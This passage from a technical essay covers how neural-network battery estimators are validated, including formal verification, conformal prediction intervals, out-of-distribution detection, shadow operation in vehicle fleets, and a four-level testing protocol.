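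Aviation has a closer parallel to battery life prediction. In 2023 EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that predicts the remaining life of bearings for maintenance on the ground. Slides by Cofer (2023) list stability, robustness and monotonicity among the properties they checked. Clavière, also of Collins, describes a way to bound a network's error between test points by repeatedly subdividing a low-dimensional input space. This method would suit an estimator that uses only the present voltage, current and temperature.

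### How large a model can the tools handle?

The competition's organizers set problems on networks ranging from 100 parameters to 138 million, but a tool scores nothing on a problem if it runs out of time. The Collins remaining-life networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, have been a benchmark since 2022. EASA nevertheless concluded that the tools need further development before they scale to real applications.

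The difficulty depends on the range of inputs a proof must cover as well as on network size. Most results for large networks cover tiny neighborhoods, such as one image with slightly altered pixels, whereas the range rule covers everything the sensors can report. With three inputs, software can cut each range into 100 pieces and check a million small boxes. The LSTM that Skoglund and colleagues tested has 900 inputs, and cutting each range once would produce $2^{900}$ boxes. Whole-range proofs are therefore realistic for small estimators with few inputs, but for long records engineers mostly have to settle for proofs around measured data. This qualifies Skoglund and colleagues' view that most learned models are too opaque for formal methods.

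Onboard estimators have to be small. *Onboard Battery Pack State of Charge Estimation Using a Trained Neural Network* (Jones, 2022) describes one at the battery maker Gotion that needs less than 2 kilobytes of permanent memory, enough for about 500 four-byte weights. It runs in 51 microseconds on the company's production BMS chip. Exact methods can probably handle a network of that size, though Gotion checked it only by testing.

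For larger networks, some tools don't provide certain results. NNV includes a method that samples inputs and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. SobolBox can report that a rule holds when its search has found no violation, which its developer calls high-confidence but unsound. An assessor who receives a "verified" model should ask whether the result was a proof, a probabilistic guarantee, or a search that found no violation.

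The verifier can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Second place in 2026 went to a tool built in two months with the AI system Claude Code, so battery companies may soon be able to build verifiers for their own models easily. They would have to check those verifiers too.

Rounding adds a smaller gap, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while chips round every number. Ladner and colleagues report that whether an input very close to a limit counts as a counterexample can depend on the details of how the software runs the network. The results of Gotion's network differed by 0.0002 on average between a desktop computer and the BMS chip. A proof that leaves a margin larger than this difference would still apply to the chip.

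### Evidence that a proof cannot supply

Measurements are needed to show that a model predicts a real battery's behavior correctly, because a proof only establishes properties of the model. An estimator could obey all three SOC rules and still be 8 points too low on every cell in a fleet. Kumar makes the same point about soil, noting that a solver's guarantee does not show that the model predicts real events correctly.

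#### Capacity tests and opened cells

A reference capacity test is the most direct check on SOH. A technician fully charges the battery, lets it rest, and discharges it slowly at a set temperature while an accurate instrument measures the charge it delivers. The test takes hours and puts the battery out of service, so operators can run it only on a sample of batteries.

The reference measurement also has error. *Large Models for Battery Prognostics and Health Management* notes that manufacturers define these tests differently, so two laboratories can measure different capacities for the same cell. The instrument adds error too. The tester used for Pal and colleagues' data had a 75 A range and an accuracy that was presumably 0.1 percent of full scale, or 75 mA. If it were off by that much throughout a one-hour discharge of the 3 Ah cell, the measured capacity would be wrong by 2.5 percent,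 which is too much to confirm a claimed accuracy of 1 percent.

A capacity test cannot show why a cell has aged. If a model attributes the aging to lithium plating or a loss of graphite, the only direct check is to open cells and look. This evidence is scarce because an opened cell cannot go back into service, and it is biased toward lasting damage because some plated lithium may have dissolved again before the cell is opened. Engineers should choose some of the cells at random, because opening only those the model flagged would reveal its false alarms but none of its misses.

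#### Calibrated intervals

A model's margin of error helps a buyer or operator only if it is calibrated. For example, its 90 percent intervals should contain the measured value 90 percent of the time.

Conformal prediction is a simple way to build such intervals around any model. A developer takes $n$ batteries that played no part in training, measures their capacity, and sorts the model's errors by size. The margin $q$ is the error in position

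$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where $\alpha$ is the share of misses the developer will accept. With 19 batteries and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 3.2 points, the model reports an SOH of 82 percent as "78.8 to 85.2". For a new battery from the same population, the chance that the interval contains the measured SOH is at least 90 percent, even if the model is a black box with no physics in it. A poor model simply gets wide intervals.

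The guarantee requires more batteries as the allowed error rate falls. An interval that misses at most 1 percent of the time needs data from at least 99 batteries, and one that misses at most once in a million needs 999,999. Much the same obstacle stops developers from ruling out rare failures by testing.

The condition most likely to fail is that the batteries used to set the error margins come from the same population as those in service. Margins from laboratory cells may not hold for cells on the road, and margins from young batteries may not hold for old ones. Each battery should also count only once, because 1,000 cycles from one cell give far fewer than 1,000 independent errors.

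The guarantee is also an average across batteries. If nine batteries in ten are warm, intervals that are right 95 percent of the time for warm batteries and only 45 percent of the time for cold ones are still right 90 percent of the time overall. The developer can solve this by setting separate margins for warm and cold batteries, if there are enough of each.

#### Detecting unfamiliar data

Because intervals and error rates hold only for familiar conditions, the BMS needs a way to detect unfamiliar ones. MathWorks' *Test and Verify Deep Learning Network for Battery State of Charge Estimation* demonstrates a detector that learns how the network normally responds to its training data and flags inputs that produce unusual responses. To test it, the developers added a growing drift to the voltage in 40 records, imitating a failing sensor. The detector classified 92 percent of all records correctly,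 just above the 90 percent target.

That percentage is hard to interpret because it includes the unaltered records. In a set of 500 with 40 altered, a detector that never flagged anything would also score 92 percent. The share of drifting records caught would be more informative. The drift was also large, reaching a fifth of the voltage scale by the end of each altered record. An offset of 10 mV, enough to mislead an SOC estimate on an LFP cell, would be much harder to spot.

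A detector of this kind measures how unfamiliar a record is, not whether the estimate is wrong. The estimate for an unfamiliar record may be accurate, and a cell with a hidden short can produce a familiar-looking record. The detector's value depends on how the BMS responds, for example by reducing the charging current and falling back on coulomb counting until the battery is next full.

#### Shadow operation

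A model can also run in real vehicles before anything depends on it. In shadow operation, the BMS calculates and records both the new estimate and the existing one, but uses only the existing one. Gotion did this with its SOC network in early 2021 because it had trained the network on charging tests of single cells and needed to know whether it would work on a whole pack, which has fewer sensors per cell.

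The prototype combined the network's output with a charge count and gave the network weight only during charging. In a simulated charge near 0 °C, its estimate started at 50 percent when the true figure was 10 percent, then corrected itself once charging began. The rate rule would have forbidden this correction without an exemption for restarts. The prototype's error was 0.5 percent in that simulation and 2 percent in a car that charged for 6.5 hours at between 18 and 11 °C, which was still within the 3 percent target.

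Jones presents this as a case for further development, and it supports little more than that. The published vehicle result covers one slow charge, with no driving. The cells reached 4.2 V, well above the range of an LFP cell, so the test did not include the flat voltage curve that makes SOC estimation hardest.

Shadow operation solves the problem of unrepresentative data because the data come from the cars that will run the model. A fleet of 100,000 cars also collects 100,000 battery-years of data every year, far more than any laboratory. But engineers still need a full charge or a capacity test to learn which estimate was wrong when the two disagree, and even matching estimates may both be off because of the same sensor offset. A shadow model also never changes the charging current. Once it takes control, its errors can change how the battery charges and create conditions that never arose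 during the trial.

### A layered protocol

The 2026 review of large battery models, which can have up to billions of parameters, argues that a low test error cannot show whether a model has learned how resistance and lithium loss are related or has only memorized the usual shape of an aging curve. It therefore proposes combining several kinds of check, set out in four levels.

| Level | What developers check | Examples |
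|---|---|---|
| Physical plausibility | Predictions obey known limits | Resistance rises steadily with age; the resting-voltage curve is thermodynamically possible |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches how often the model is right | Error rates late in life, where training data are thin |
| Diagnostic sensitivity | The model detects faults hundreds of cycles before the cell fails | Cells with deliberate faults, scored by warning time and false alarms |
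| Generalization | The model copes with conditions missing from its training data | Training on nickel-manganese-cobalt cells and testing on LFP; training at 25 °C and testing at 45 °C |

The review suggests measuring calibration with the expected calibration error. Developers group predictions by confidence, then average the gaps between each group's confidence and the share of its predictions that were correct. If predictions with 90 percent confidence are correct 70 percent of the time, that group's gap is 20 percentage points.

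At the first level, the review proposes detecting violations automatically by comparing predictions with physics-based simulations. This check would miss any effect the simulation leaves out, such as lithium plating. For a small onboard estimator, engineers could instead prove that it obeys explicit rules. The proof would cover every input, and the rules would be open to challenge.

The third level is the hardest to carry out because it needs damaged cells whose faults resemble those that develop in service. Boeing's tests of the 787 battery lacked such cells. Some faults may also give much less warning than hundreds of cycles.

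The review sets no pass marks, and the right ones depend on how the model will be used. A model that will only run on LFP cells does not need to work on another chemistry. The fourth level then tests whether it becomes less confident when someone connects the wrong battery, or whether it produces what the review calls "dangerously overconfident predictions".

Shadow operation is not among the four levels, but it would fit naturally after them because it is the only check that uses the actual fleet. The order also saves money, because a developer can find out that an estimator breaks the voltage rule before paying for the other checks. Software can look for impossible outputs in minutes, while calibration needs measured capacities and fault detection needs deliberately damaged cells.
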